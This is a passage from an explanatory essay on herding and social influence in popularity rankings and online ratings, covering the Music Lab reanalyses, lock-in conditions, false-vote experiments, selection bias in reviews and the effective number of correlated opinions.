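The worlds with false rankings show the same pattern. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that swapped counts, the swap favored the less appealing song. The better song then gained ground in all 20 pairs, in both worlds. By the second half of the downloads, the song that had dropped from first place to last was ahead of the one that had replaced it, by 75 to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. This is compatible with the self-fulfilling prophecies in *Leading the Herd Astray*, because an inflated count did bring a weak song extra downloads, but too few to keep its false lead.

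Van de Rijt tested whether the original Music Lab worlds were correcting themselves. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with those in the independent world. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, which repeated Music Lab with AI agents, also recomputed the human results. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid worlds and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the list worlds.

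Even without copying, the correlation would be below 1, because a few hundred downloads spread over 48 songs give a noisy ranking. Van de Rijt estimated how high it could be by drawing samples of the same size from the independent world. For the second half, this benchmark was 0.79 in the grid experiment and 0.75 in the list experiment. The early error was therefore almost fully corrected in the grid worlds but only partly corrected in the list worlds.

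The exception was one of the list worlds, where the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In both halves of the experiment, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere was ahead there of the song that came first in all the other worlds. One world is not enough to tell whether this was lock-in or noise.

Van de Rijt suggests that the download counts helped correct the early errors. The first visitors had no guidance and tried only a few of the 48 songs, so many missed the best ones. Later visitors mostly tried songs that others had already downloaded, which tended to be better. Copying spread the discoveries of a few visitors as well as their mistakes.

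### What the two readings of Music Lab dispute

Salganik and colleagues concluded that copying makes success inherently unpredictable. They thought more participants would not have changed the results much, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off before the experiment ended. Van de Rijt concluded that popularity was moving toward appeal and would probably have continued.

These conclusions are mostly about different things. Suppose a song gets 10 percent of the downloads in one world and 20 percent in another, but comes first in both. Its share is unpredictable, but there is no lock-in. Van de Rijt accepts that copying exaggerates differences in popularity and makes their size hard to predict, and claims only that copying rarely keeps a worse option ahead of a better one for long.

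The levelling-off is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both measures use cumulative counts, which include every early download, so they change slowly even if the latest visitors choose differently. Splitting the downloads into earlier and later halves makes a recent change easier to see.

The remaining disagreement is whether the songs would have ended up in the same order in every world if the experiment had run longer. In the grid worlds they probably would have, apart from songs of nearly equal appeal. The list worlds are less clear. In the recomputation in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, downloads by the first 30 visitors to a list world predicted later popularity better than appeal did, while appeal was the better predictor in the grid worlds.

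A model by Borghesi and Bouchaud supports the same conclusion. It assumes that people choose songs based on general appeal, personal taste and current popularity, with a number J setting how much popularity counts. If J is below about 0.29, worlds with enough people all end up with the same shares. If it is higher, they can stay different forever. The grid results fit a J of about 0.17, well below the threshold, and the list results fit a J of about 0.30, close to it. These estimates are rough because the model leaves out listening before downloading, and other values for its remaining parameters would also fit the independent world.

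How many songs people try may matter as much as the layout. In Salganik and Watts's worlds with older visitors, people listened to about twice as many songs as in the earlier list worlds. The songs' success appeared to be less unpredictable, even though they were again listed in order of popularity. The researchers suspect that few good songs went unnoticed because people listened to so many.

### An experiment run to convergence

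None of the earlier experiments ran long enough to show a complete correction, so van de Rijt designed one that would. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each answered seven two-option questions, on wallpaper, houseware, modern art, music, a visual puzzle, environmental proposals and an election between film stars. Van de Rijt chose pairs that were hard to decide between, but in each pair one option, A, was clearly less popular among people who saw no counts, receiving 31 to 41 percent of their choices.

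Most of the other participants saw counts that began with a false lead for A of at least 100 choices to fewer than ten. About half of the first 100 people chose A, somewhat fewer of the next 100 did, and later people consistently preferred B. B overtook A in all seven questions. Between 34 and 43 percent of everyone who saw these counts chose A, close to the result without counts.

The outcome differed when popularity also determined which options people could see. In another version, with the same false lead, each participant saw only the options that two randomly drawn earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the newcomer never saw B, and the computer recorded another choice of A. Choices locked in on the worse option in two of the seven questions, those about the election and the environmental proposals.

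A short calculation shows why limited exposure is so powerful. Let x be A's current share and q the probability that someone who sees both options picks A. A newcomer sees only A with probability x² and sees both options with probability 2x(1 − x), so the chance that the next choice is A is

x² + 2x(1 − x)q

This exceeds x whenever q is above ½. In the two questions that locked in, 54 and 55 percent of those who saw both options picked A. They were probably responding to the counts, which stayed heavily in A's favour because so few people had the chance to choose B.

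Even when q is below ½, correction is slow. With x at 93 percent and q at 40 percent, the next choice has about a 92 percent chance of being A, so A's lead barely shrinks. When everyone could see both options, the same lead began to collapse within the first 100 choices.

### When being slightly ahead is enough

Not all experiments find self-correction. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by examining how people choose between two options that are almost equally popular. Many people may pay little attention to the size of a lead and choose whichever option is ahead. The chance that a newcomer chooses an option then jumps when it goes from just behind to just ahead. The paper calls the size of this jump, M, the marginal majority effect, and compares it with d, the gap between the two options' shares of new choices when they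 are tied.

The worse option can keep a lead if M is larger than d. Suppose that B, the better option, wins 60 percent of choices when the two are tied and A wins the other 40 percent, so d is 20 points. Suppose also that people respond only to which option is ahead, and that B gains as much share from leading as it loses from trailing. M is then twice the share B loses by trailing.

| Cost of trailing | M | B's share of new choices when ahead | B's share of new choices when behind | Final result |
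|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | 65% | 55% | B leads with 65% |
| 20 points | 40 points | 80% | 40% | B leads with 80%, or A leads with 60% |

If trailing lowers B's share of new choices by 5 points, B still gets most of them and eventually catches up. If trailing lowers B's share by 20 points, A gets 60 percent of new choices while it is ahead, so an early lead for A tends to grow. The turning point is a 10-point drop, where M equals d.

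It is possible to work out how often A wins in the second case. If A is one choice ahead, the chance that B never catches up is 1 − 40/60, or one in three. If B is one choice ahead, the chance that A never catches up is 1 − 20/80, or three in four. Starting from a tie, A therefore takes a permanent lead at the next choice with probability 0.4 × ⅓ = 0.133, and B does so with probability 0.6 × ¾ = 0.45. Otherwise they return to a tie and the process starts again. A's overall chance of a lasting lead is

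0.133 / (0.133 + 0.45), or about 23 percent.

This kind of lock-in can occur even when the leading option holds only a modest majority. A settles at 60 percent, and would fall to that level and stay there even if it started at 95 percent. An observer who saw only the start of this decline might mistake it for self-correction. This weakens the evidence for self-correction from some of the studies that van de Rijt reanalysed, because they measured the response to large majorities but not to narrow ones. His own experiment does not have this problem, because A's share fell below 50 percent.

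If influence instead grows smoothly with popularity, lock-in requires much more copying. With a standard S-shaped curve and the same 60:40 split at a tie, A can hold a lead only if, once about four in five earlier people have chosen it, about four in five newcomers do too, so any lasting lead is large.

### Testing the condition

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested their condition on three experiments with parallel worlds. They counted a question as lock-in if the less appealing option had a majority at the end of at least one world. Lock-in occurred in 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, but in only 5 of the 29 where it was not.

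Van de Rijt's experiment provided seven of the questions, none of which locked in. In five of them, A's share of new choices rose by 7 to 23 points when A went from just behind to just ahead. However, the questions with large jumps also had large differences in appeal. The researchers think those questions would probably have locked in if their options had been closer in appeal. The seven corrections are therefore not strong evidence about options of nearly equal appeal.

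In another experiment, Macy and colleagues (2019) asked Republicans and Democrats in the United States whether they agreed with 20 statements. Participants saw which party's supporters were more in favour so far, but not by how much. On 19 of the statements, the party that was less inclined to agree when answering independently ended up agreeing more in at least one world. Because participants could not tell a narrow lead from a large one, both had the same influence. This experiment accounts for most of the cases of lock-in, so the overall success rate is weaker evidence about websites that display exact counts.

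The third experiment, by Frey and van de Rijt in 2021, did show participants exactly how many earlier people had picked each answer. Participants answered 30 questions, ten each on visual puzzles, art history and geometry. Answers locked in on some questions but not on others. The jump was largest for geometry and smallest for the visual puzzles, which suggests that people rely more on the majority when they do not trust their own judgement.

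A majority at the end of a short run can still disappear later, so some of the recorded cases may not have been permanent. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also used the same data to measure the jumps and to check for lock-in, but the results were similar when they used separate data for each. The condition applies only to two options, and no equivalent theory exists yet for a market such as Music Lab, where 48 songs compete and each can gain by overtaking the song above it.

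### Which markets are likely to lock in

Popularity is most likely to correct an early error when people can easily find unpopular options and judge them for themselves. One example is a site where visitors can sample any song before downloading it, especially if some songs are clearly better than others. An early error is more likely to persist when two products are similar and buyers can easily see which is ahead but lack the expertise to compare them. The harm is then usually limited, because the worse product is only slightly worse. Mechanisms that can hide a much better option are more dangerous.

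Limited exposure is one way popularity preserves an early error. A shop with little shelf space may stock only bestsellers, and news media give more coverage to people who are already famous. Scientists come across highly cited papers more easily than obscure ones. People who hear of products only through acquaintances are in much the same position as the participants who saw only what two earlier people had chosen. They may never learn that a better option exists. A list sorted by popularity limits exposure less severely, because although lower items get less attention, a good one can still rise by overtaking its neighbours one at a time.

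Lock-in can also occur when an option becomes more useful as more people choose it, as with a technical standard, or when people punish those who deviate. In a bank run, even a depositor who knows the bank is sound may do best to withdraw before everyone else does.

Even when correction is certain, it may come too late. If the better option wins 60 percent of new choices, each newcomer reduces its deficit by an average of 0.2 choices, so a false lead of 100 takes about 500 newcomers to erase. A popular song may get that many listeners in minutes, but a post that disappears from a feed after a day may never reach that many people. Sellers can therefore profit from fake early downloads even if buyers eventually find the better product.

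## Ratings given after trying a product

In Banerjee's example, everyone ends up at restaurant A and their choices are almost no evidence of its quality, but they also eat there and can rate the food. Suppose that A is the worse restaurant, and that 60 percent of meals at a bad restaurant disappoint, compared with 40 percent at a good one. A single complaint is weak evidence, favoring "bad" over "good" by only 3:2. But if 60 of 100 diners complain and 40 praise the food, the 20 extra complaints together favor "bad" by (3/2)<sup>20</sup>, or more than 3,000:1. Honest ratings could therefore end a cascade that would continue forever if diners saw only each other's choices.

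Diners also have little reason to hide what they think. Bob rates the restaurant after he has eaten, so agreeing with Ann can't improve his meal. But this argument depends on earlier ratings not swaying him, and on raters being much like the people who read their ratings.

Social influence bias is the change in a person's rating caused by seeing earlier ratings. In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, MIT management professor Sinan Aral describes how it affected him. He thought a New York restaurant was average and was about to give it three stars on Yelp when he noticed a five-star review that praised its low prices. He gave it four. His rating was not necessarily less accurate, since the reviewer may have reminded him of something true. But a reader who treats the two reviews as independent will overestimate how much evidence they provide.

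### False votes on a news site

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. Readers could judge a comment by reading it, so their votes, like restaurant ratings, could draw on direct experience. As the LessWrong post *Meta* points out, the site did not sort comments by popularity, so a false upvote did not also give a comment a better position.

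The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of a control comment. Later readers did not downvote these comments any more than usual, so nothing cancelled the early advantage. On average, the comments' final scores were 25 percent higher, which is only about half a point because the average score on the site was 1.9. But the false upvote also made a comment 30 percent more likely to reach a score of 10 or more. Deleting the false upvote would not undo this, because the real votes it had attracted would remain.

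A false downvote made readers more likely to downvote a comment, but it also made them more likely to upvote it, and the two effects cancelled out. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, Aral attributes this to people being more sceptical of others' negative opinions. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, suggested that the site might simply have a positive bias.

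The paper attributes the asymmetry to a combination of changes of opinion, higher turnout and a general tendency to upvote. Both kinds of false vote attracted more voters, and most votes on this site were upvotes. An invented example, with scores that exclude the false vote itself, shows how this can produce the asymmetry.

| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Share of upvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
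| No false vote | 8 | 2 | 80% | 6 |
| False upvote | 12 | 2 | 86% | 10 |
| False downvote | 10 | 4 | 71% | 6 |

Here the false downvote changes the share of upvotes more than the false upvote does, but extra voters keep the score stable. A stable score therefore does not prove that readers resisted the false downvote or were trying to correct an unfair vote. Some probably were, since friends of a comment's author were especially quick to defend it.

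Because turnout was higher, the false votes may have changed who voted rather than what anyone thought. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence of this. The researchers observed the same users repeatedly, so they could compare how similar users voted with and without a false vote. The share of upvotes changed within these groups.

Upvotes attracted more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers detected no such herding in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. False downvotes can also lower a post's final score. In an experiment by Glenski and Weninger on Reddit, described in Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, posts given a random upvote ended up with scores 11 percent higher than the control group, and posts given a random downvote ended up 5 percent lower. Some of this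 difference may have come from the posts' position on the page, since Reddit can rank posts by their votes.

### The same beer on two websites

Reading a comment takes seconds, and people may vote on it with hardly any thought. People who review beer on specialist websites pay closer attention, scoring its look, smell, taste, feel and overall quality. In *When Sheep Shop*, Lederrey and West (2018) looked for social influence bias on two such sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, without planting any false ratings. They found beers whose first rating was high on one site and low on the other. If that difference was due to luck, later ratings should differ between the sites only if the first rating influenced them.

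Lederrey and West matched beers across the sites by brewery, name and alcohol content, and adjusted for how generously each site's users scored beer each year. They counted a first rating as very high if it was in the top 15 percent for the site, and very low if it was in the bottom 15 percent. About 250 beers with at least five ratings on each site had a very high first rating on one site and a very low one on the other.

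The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the beer had started well. Lederrey and West describe the gap as roughly constant over the first five ratings, although their figures put it closer to a third of a standard deviation by the fifth. For beers with at least 20 ratings on each site, the long-run averages still differed by 0.28 standard deviations. There was no sign that users eventually made up for a bad start, whereas users of the news site had made up for false downvotes.

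The weakness of this design is that nobody assigned the first ratings at random. About three quarters of BeerAdvocate's users were American, compared with 38 percent of RateBeer's. If Americans like a certain beer more than other people do, its first rating and its later ratings will all tend to be higher on BeerAdvocate, even if the first rating influences no one. Lederrey and West checked this for the most common styles and countries of origin, and found that the higher first rating came from each site about equally often. But that does not rule out differences in taste for individual beers.

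### Films in the wrong place

Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016), in *Culling the Herd*, found much less lasting harm in a market where people paid between $1.30 and $5.20 to rent each film. A telecommunications company added a menu of popular films to its video-on-demand service and experimented with it for 24 weeks in 2012. The menu ranked 15 films by recent "likes". In some weeks the company swapped the like counts of randomly chosen films, which also swapped their positions.

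The false counts affected what people rented. Moving a film up one place increased its weekly rentals by about 4 percent. But films moved up received 16 percent fewer rentals and 33 percent fewer likes than correctly placed films in the same position, while films moved down received 28 percent more rentals and 30 percent more likes. Van de Rijt found a similar pattern in choices, where influence is real but too weak to sustain a false lead. If the list had kept updating from new likes, the films would probably have moved back towards their correct places.

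Viewers also seem to have judged the films for themselves. When two films on the menu swapped places, their combined revenue rose by about 23 percent, but likes per rental fell by about 16 percent, as more rentals went to people who enjoyed the films less.

Rentals of the misplaced films returned to their expected level in about four weeks. This is limited evidence of self-correction, because the company restored the true counts at the end of each false week. The effect did not last long after the deception ended, but viewers might not have overcome a false count left in place, as the false votes on the news site were.

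### Cost, knowledge and time

Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that people may give more accurate feedback when they have paid for something, but their own data offer little support for this. Among the subscribers who could see the likes, moving a film up one place added about three weekly rentals if it cost more than about $4, but fewer than one if it was cheaper. Viewers relied more on other people's opinions when more money was at stake. This result concerns choosing a film rather than rating it, so people might still rate more carefully after paying. But beer drinkers usually pay too, and their ratings appear to have followed earlier ones.

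Outside knowledge is a better explanation. The researchers measured how well known each film was by the number of people who had rated it on IMDb. The effect of changing position was 84 percent smaller for the best-known quarter of films than for the rest. Customers could have heard about these films from trailers, critics or friends, whereas a reader of a new comment has only the comment to judge by.

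An experiment at a hotel in Rimini, Italy, tested whether personal knowledge has the same effect on ratings. Cicognani, Figini and Magnani (2022), in *Social influence bias in ratings*, asked departing guests to rate their stay online. One group read that at least 17 earlier guests had given the hotel five out of five, another read that at least 17 had given it three, and a control group read neither. Both statements were true, although 130 guests had given it a five.

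Guests who read about the fives were about 32 percentage points more likely to give a five themselves. Reading about the threes had no significant effect overall, but it lowered the ratings of first-time guests. The fives also influenced first-time guests more than returning ones. This is consistent with people relying less on others as their own experience grows, as did the students who stopped following restaurant queues once they knew the food. However, the evidence is thin because only 67 guests took part and just over a quarter were newcomers, so each group had only about six newcomers.

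The length of a study also affects its conclusion. Suppose that each person's rating is halfway between their own opinion and the average they see. If the first rating is two stars too high and everyone else's own opinion is accurate, the average recovers, but slowly:

| Number of ratings | Error in the average without influence | Error if raters go halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 stars | 0.50 stars |
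| 100 | 0.02 stars | 0.23 stars |
| 1,000 | 0.002 stars | 0.07 stars |

Someone who looked at this process after 20 ratings would report a lasting bias, even though the bias would be almost gone after 1,000.

The same rule can be used to check the beer study. The extreme first ratings were probably about three standard deviations apart, so a gap of half a standard deviation in the next rating suggests that drinkers moved about a sixth of the way towards the average. The gap should then have shrunk by two thirds by the fifth rating, as ordinary ratings diluted the first one, but it shrank by only about a third. The long-run gap of 0.28 is also hard to explain with this rule, which predicts about that gap for a beer with exactly 20 ratings but only 0.07 for one with 100. The matched beers with at least 20 ratings had well over 100 on average. Early ratings may carry more weight than the rule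 allows, or the two sites' users may really have disagreed about some of the beers. The news site experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ratings influence each other, though its subject is further from shopping.

### Who gives ratings

Ratings can mislead even when raters don't influence each other. In their survey *Online Reviews*, Rossi and Bondi (2026) distinguish a product's quality from its raters' expectations and tastes, and from who ends up writing a review.

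Suppose a restaurant serves very spicy food. Half the town would give it five stars and the other half two, so the average opinion is 3.5. People have a fair idea of what they like, so 90 percent of those who would enjoy the food go there, but only 10 percent of those who wouldn't. If every diner leaves an honest rating, the average is 4.7. If half of the people who dislike spicy food then try it because of this score, the food stays the same but the average across everyone who has eaten there falls to 3.9.

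*On Information Distortions in Online Ratings* (Besbes and Scarsini, 2018) shows mathematically that if customers treat the average rating as a measure of quality, the average eventually settles, but customers generally overestimate the product. More ratings don't help, because they come from the same kind of buyer. Customers can still learn the true quality if they all use a simple rule to correct for this selection.

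Who buys a product also changes as ratings accumulate. In *Learning from Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model customers who see the existing ratings, decide whether to buy and then leave a review. When the ratings are poor, only people with a strong taste for the product still buy it, and they tend to like it. A run of good reviews after a bad start may therefore mean only that less keen customers have stopped buying. Rational customers take into account who would have bought the product at each stage, and under suitable conditions they learn its quality quickly. A customer who sees only a star average would struggle to make this correction.

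Selection is one explanation for the many five-star ratings on sites such as Amazon. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang tested it by asking 66 students to rate a randomly selected music CD. Most of the students' ratings were in the middle of the scale, while the same CD's ratings on Amazon were heavily skewed towards five stars. The researchers concluded that Amazon's reviewers were more positive because they had chosen to buy the CD. But Aral wrote to them and learned that the students had not seen any earlier ratings. The experiment removed both selection and social influence, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

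People with strong opinions may also be more likely to write reviews. Cicognani and colleagues found no sign of this at the hotel, where guests who had never posted a review gave an average rating of 4.59, compared with 4.63 for those who had. This evidence is weak, partly because the sample was small and partly because very good and very bad ratings could cancel out in the average.

When tastes differ, even an unbiased average rating may not help a particular buyer much. *Beyond the Stars* (2025) reports an online experiment in which ratings did not make consumers better off in such markets, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did.

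### When buying stops, ratings stop

Ratings can correct a cascade of buying, because every unhappy buyer adds evidence against the product, but a cascade of refusal produces no ratings. In *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings* (2016), Conlon, Healy and Yoon tested this asymmetry in the laboratory, using a model Yoon had developed. Participants in groups of eight or nine decided in turn whether to buy a product that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a private signal that was right five times in nine. In one version of the game, the computer also published a truthful rating of each buyer's experience, which matched the product's quality four times in seven.

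Suppose Ann buys the product and has a good experience. Her purchase multiplies the odds that the product is good by 5:4 and her rating multiplies them by 4:3, which brings them to 5:3. Bob should buy even if his own signal is bad, since the odds would still be 4:3. But if he and Carol both have bad experiences, each of their ratings multiplies the odds by 3:4, which brings them down to 15:16. Dan should then follow his own signal again, which ends the cascade.

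If Ann and Bob both refuse, everyone after them refuses too, as in the basic model. Nobody tries the product, so if it is good, there are no ratings to reveal the mistake. In Yoon's model, ratings can even make things worse when the product is good, because a few unlucky early buyers can put everyone else off.

Participants departed from the model's predictions mainly by buying too much. Without ratings, cascades of buying should have been about as common as cascades of refusal, but they were nearly four times as common. Participants may have found refusing dull, since it guaranteed a payoff of zero and left them with nothing to watch. This bias may be weaker outside the laboratory, where a diner who refuses one restaurant can go to another. The bias also led people to break out of cascades of refusal, and mistaken refusals did not increase significantly when ratings were available.

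With ratings, the average buying cascade shortened from 3.22 decisions to 2.24. Whether this shows that ratings correct mistakes depends on how a cascade is defined. Conlon and colleagues counted a cascade as over when the ratings gave people a reason to consult their own signals again, even if they kept buying. The average run of consecutive purchases fell only from 2.93 to 2.71, which was not a significant change. The ratings supplied information that could have changed people's decisions but often didn't.

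Demand rarely falls to zero on a real website, but a product that few people see collects few ratings. When the video-on-demand company moved a film from the popular menu to its general catalogue, rentals among the subscribers who could see likes fell by 37 percent. People who found the film could still give it a like, but there were fewer of them.

### Averages and rank order

People can still use a biased average to choose the best product. If every restaurant's score is half a star too high, a diner who picks the one with the highest score still picks the best. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings?* (2013) describes an early version of Besbes and Scarsini's model in which herding has a similar effect. When raters move towards the existing average, the final average can be well above or below what independent raters would have produced, but a product usually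 keeps its rank among its competitors. When raters instead exaggerate their opinions to pull the average towards what they think it should be, they distort the final score much less.

This result comes from a model and applies to the long run. Before then, the halfway rule implies that rankings can be wrong. Suppose one restaurant deserves an average 0.3 stars higher than another, but the worse one's first rating is two stars too high. After 20 ratings, the worse restaurant's average is still half a star too high, so it ranks first. After 100 ratings, the error has fallen to 0.23 stars and the better restaurant is ahead. If they differed by a full star, the order would already be correct after 20 ratings. Herding is therefore most likely to reverse the order of products that are similar or have few ratings.

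The beer study shows how large the early disturbance can be. Lederrey and West ranked the beers by their second rating on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Beers averaged 61 percent on the site where they had started well and 43 percent on the other. By the fifth rating, the gap had narrowed from 18 points to 10, but many readers might already have chosen another beer.

Selection can change how products rank even when there are plenty of ratings, because different products attract different raters. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* studies film ratings on two platforms. Experienced users tended to watch better films than novices, judging by measures such as Academy Awards. They also gave lower ratings than novices to more than 98 percent of films. Better films therefore had stricter raters, which narrowed the gap between their average ratings and those of weaker films. Correcting for this reversed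 the order in more than 8 percent of comparisons between films, and the corrected ratings agreed better with the outside measures of quality.

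## Whether friends or strangers are the better source

An average rating mixes the opinions of people whose tastes may be nothing like the reader's. Someone who can't stand chillies learns little from the 4.7 stars that lovers of spicy food gave a restaurant. A few friends could offer opinions closer to the reader's own tastes, but there would be far fewer opinions to go on. Whether friends are the better source depends on how much closer their tastes are and how often they make the same mistakes as each other.

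### The case for friends

People tend to befriend others like themselves, a pattern called homophily, so friends tend to have similar tastes. *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning* (Lobel and Sadler, 2015) mentions one study in which employees choosing a health plan learned more from colleagues in a similar demographic group, and another in which farmers learned more about new techniques from farmers of similar wealth. But homophily is only a general tendency, and friends who met at work may have similar incomes and very different tastes in films.

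Readers also know their friends' biases. If Carol gives every film one star too many, Bob can subtract it. Knowing someone's preferences also makes their choices easier to interpret. In Lobel and Sadler's example, a diner who prefers Japanese food to Italian goes to a Japanese restaurant unless there is strong evidence that a nearby Italian one is better. Seeing this diner in the Japanese restaurant therefore reveals little about its quality, but seeing them in the Italian one suggests they had strong evidence that it was better. A stranger who doesn't know the diner's preference can't tell how much either choice reveals.

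Friends can also answer questions. Bob can ask whether Carol disliked the fish or the spices, and where she first heard about the restaurant. If he learns that two friends took their opinion from the same newspaper column, he can count it as one opinion. Strangers' written reviews also give reasons, but readers can seldom ask a follow-up question.

### The case for strangers

Strangers can supply many more ratings than friends can. Few people have ten friends who have seen the same film, while a website may have thousands of ratings for it. Averaging that many ratings largely cancels out random errors.

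Strangers' errors are also likely to be less correlated than friends'. Friends read the same newspapers, go to the cinema together and discuss the film on the way home. The similarity that makes friends' tastes a good guide (homophily) also gives them the same blind spots. Two strangers in different countries have fewer reasons to be wrong in the same way.

This advantage is not guaranteed. Strangers who see earlier ratings may follow them, as readers of the news site did, and people who choose the same product may resemble each other.

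### The effective number of opinions

The effective number of opinions is how many independent opinions a set of correlated ones is worth. Suppose that each rating has an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The average of n ratings then has an error with variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent ratings has an error variance of v / k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

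n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, this is n, and if r is 1, the whole group is worth one opinion. For values in between, it never exceeds 1/r, however many people join. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for information sources in general, showing that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

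Suppose people rate films out of ten with an error variance of 4, so a typical rating is off by two points. A reader can ask ten friends whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, or look up the average of 200 strangers whose errors have a correlation of 0.05.

Friends: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 opinions, with an error variance of 4 / 1.8 = 2.2

Strangers: 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.05) = 18 opinions, with an error variance of 4 / 18 = 0.22

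If everyone has the same taste, the strangers are far more accurate. Now suppose that the friends share the reader's taste exactly, while the strangers would on average rate this film g points higher or lower than the reader would. This adds g² to the strangers' expected squared error. The friends are the better source only if

g² > 2.2 − 0.22 = 1.98

which means that the crowd's taste has to differ from the reader's by more than about 1.4 points.

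Adding more friends would hardly help. Fifty friends with the same correlation count as 1.96 independent opinions, and no number of them would count as more than two. Changing the correlations matters much more, as the following combinations show for ten friends and 200 strangers.

| Friends' r | Strangers' r | Friends are worth | Strangers are worth | Friends win if the taste gap is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
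| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 18.3 | 1.4 points |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 18.3 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 points |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0 (they always win) |

These correlations are only illustrative, and a reader would find them hard to estimate because r measures the correlation between errors, not ratings. Ten friends may all praise a film because it is good. To estimate r, the reader would need to know how often friends were wrong together about films the reader later saw.

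A gap in taste also matters only if the reader can't predict it. A reader who has noticed that the crowd always rates horror films two points too high can subtract two points and still benefit from 200 opinions. The reader can also combine the two sources. With a gap of 1.4 points, friends and strangers each have an expected squared error of 2.2. If their errors are unrelated, taking the midpoint between the two averages halves this to 1.1.

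### Why the size of the group matters

The formula treats the correlation as given. *Social Learning in Networks of Friends versus Strangers* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2015) presents a model in which copying creates the correlation. In the model, people decide in turn whether to buy a product, using a private signal of its quality and the decisions they have seen others make. Tastes vary more among strangers than among friends.

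Zhang and colleagues found that friends' decisions are more informative than strangers' in small networks but less informative in large ones. They attribute this to two opposing effects. The "individual preference effect" favours friends, because people who know a buyer's tastes can infer more about a product's quality from the purchase. The "social conforming effect" favours strangers. Cascades are more likely among friends, who want the same things and so readily follow each other and stop using their private signals.

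A simplified calculation shows how the advantage can change sides. Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time. Friends have identical tastes and behave as in the basic cascade model, following their own signal in a tie. Half of the strangers decide purely by taste and the other half by their own signal, so each stranger's decision matches the product's quality 60 percent of the time. To make the contrast as sharp as possible, suppose also that strangers never copy. An observer who combines their own signal with what they see is then right this often:

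| Number of people observed | Friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 | 84% | 98% |

Four friends are a better guide than four strangers, because a friend's decision is easier to interpret. But after four decisions, friends are usually in a cascade, so the next 96 friends add almost no information, while each additional stranger still adds a little.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, strangers also copy, but less than friends do, and learning suffers if tastes in a network are too similar or too varied. The network size at which strangers become the better source therefore depends on the case. *Social Learning in a World of Friends Versus Connected Strangers*, Zhang's 2012 dissertation, reports experiments whose results agreed with the model's predictions. However, the model is about judging quality, and someone who wants to know whether a film will suit their taste has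 a further reason to ask friends.

### Learning from a few neighbours

Most people see the choices of only a few others, who in turn saw the choices of a few others. Economists call the people you can observe your neighbours in a network. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) asked when rational people in such a network end up making the right choice. They assumed that everyone wants the same thing, acts once, and knows whose choices they have seen.

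The answer depends partly on whether too many people get their information only from one small group. Acemoglu and colleagues call a finite group "excessively influential" if infinitely many people have a chance of observing nobody outside it, and that chance doesn't shrink toward zero. If everyone watches only the first ten people, later people can learn nothing from others beyond what those ten choices reveal. If no such group exists and private signals are unbounded, meaning some people have arbitrarily strong evidence, people eventually choose correctly in networks of almost any shape.

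Even a single neighbour can be enough. Someone who copies a neighbour does as well as that neighbour, and does slightly better by following their own signal instead when it is very strong. These small improvements add up along a chain of people, but they can do so slowly. For one set of signals that Lobel and Sadler use, the chance of error falls roughly with the cube root of the chain's length, so cutting it to a tenth takes a chain about 1,000 times as long.

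With bounded signals, learning fails in most common networks, just as it does when everyone sees everyone else's choices. Acemoglu and colleagues found exceptions in which some people happen to see very little of what others did. These people must rely on their own signals, so their choices give everyone else new information.

### When similar tastes help

Copying a neighbour works less well if the neighbour wants something different. Lobel and Sadler show this with a model in which people choose in turn, each seeing only the previous person's choice. Everyone would like to pick the better of two options, but people in odd positions pick the first option unless they are at least 80 percent sure that the second is better. People in even positions have the opposite bias. Although private signals can be arbitrarily strong, people's choices never become reliably correct. When the second option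 is better, people in odd positions choose wrongly at least a quarter of the time.

Homophily solves this problem only if it is strong. In another of their examples, each person observes one earlier person, and tastes cover the whole range. People eventually learn the truth only if, as the network grows, they become almost certain to observe the person whose taste is closest to their own, and a fifty-fifty chance is not enough.

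When people can see many others' choices, varied tastes become an advantage. Suppose the crowd's choices put the odds that restaurant A is better at 3:1. Most diners then go to A whatever their own signal. But a diner who loves the noodles at B enough to need odds above 3:1 before giving them up is undecided, and so goes by their own signal. If tastes vary enough, there is always someone in this position, so choices keep revealing new information.

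This benefit disappears if people sort themselves into isolated groups by taste. With bounded signals, each group can then end up in its own wrong cascade. Lobel and Sadler prove that two such groups both learn the truth if members of each keep observing the other, however rarely. A single choice by an outsider is informative because it reflects all the evidence the other group has built up. But if these observations are very rare, learning may take a very long time.

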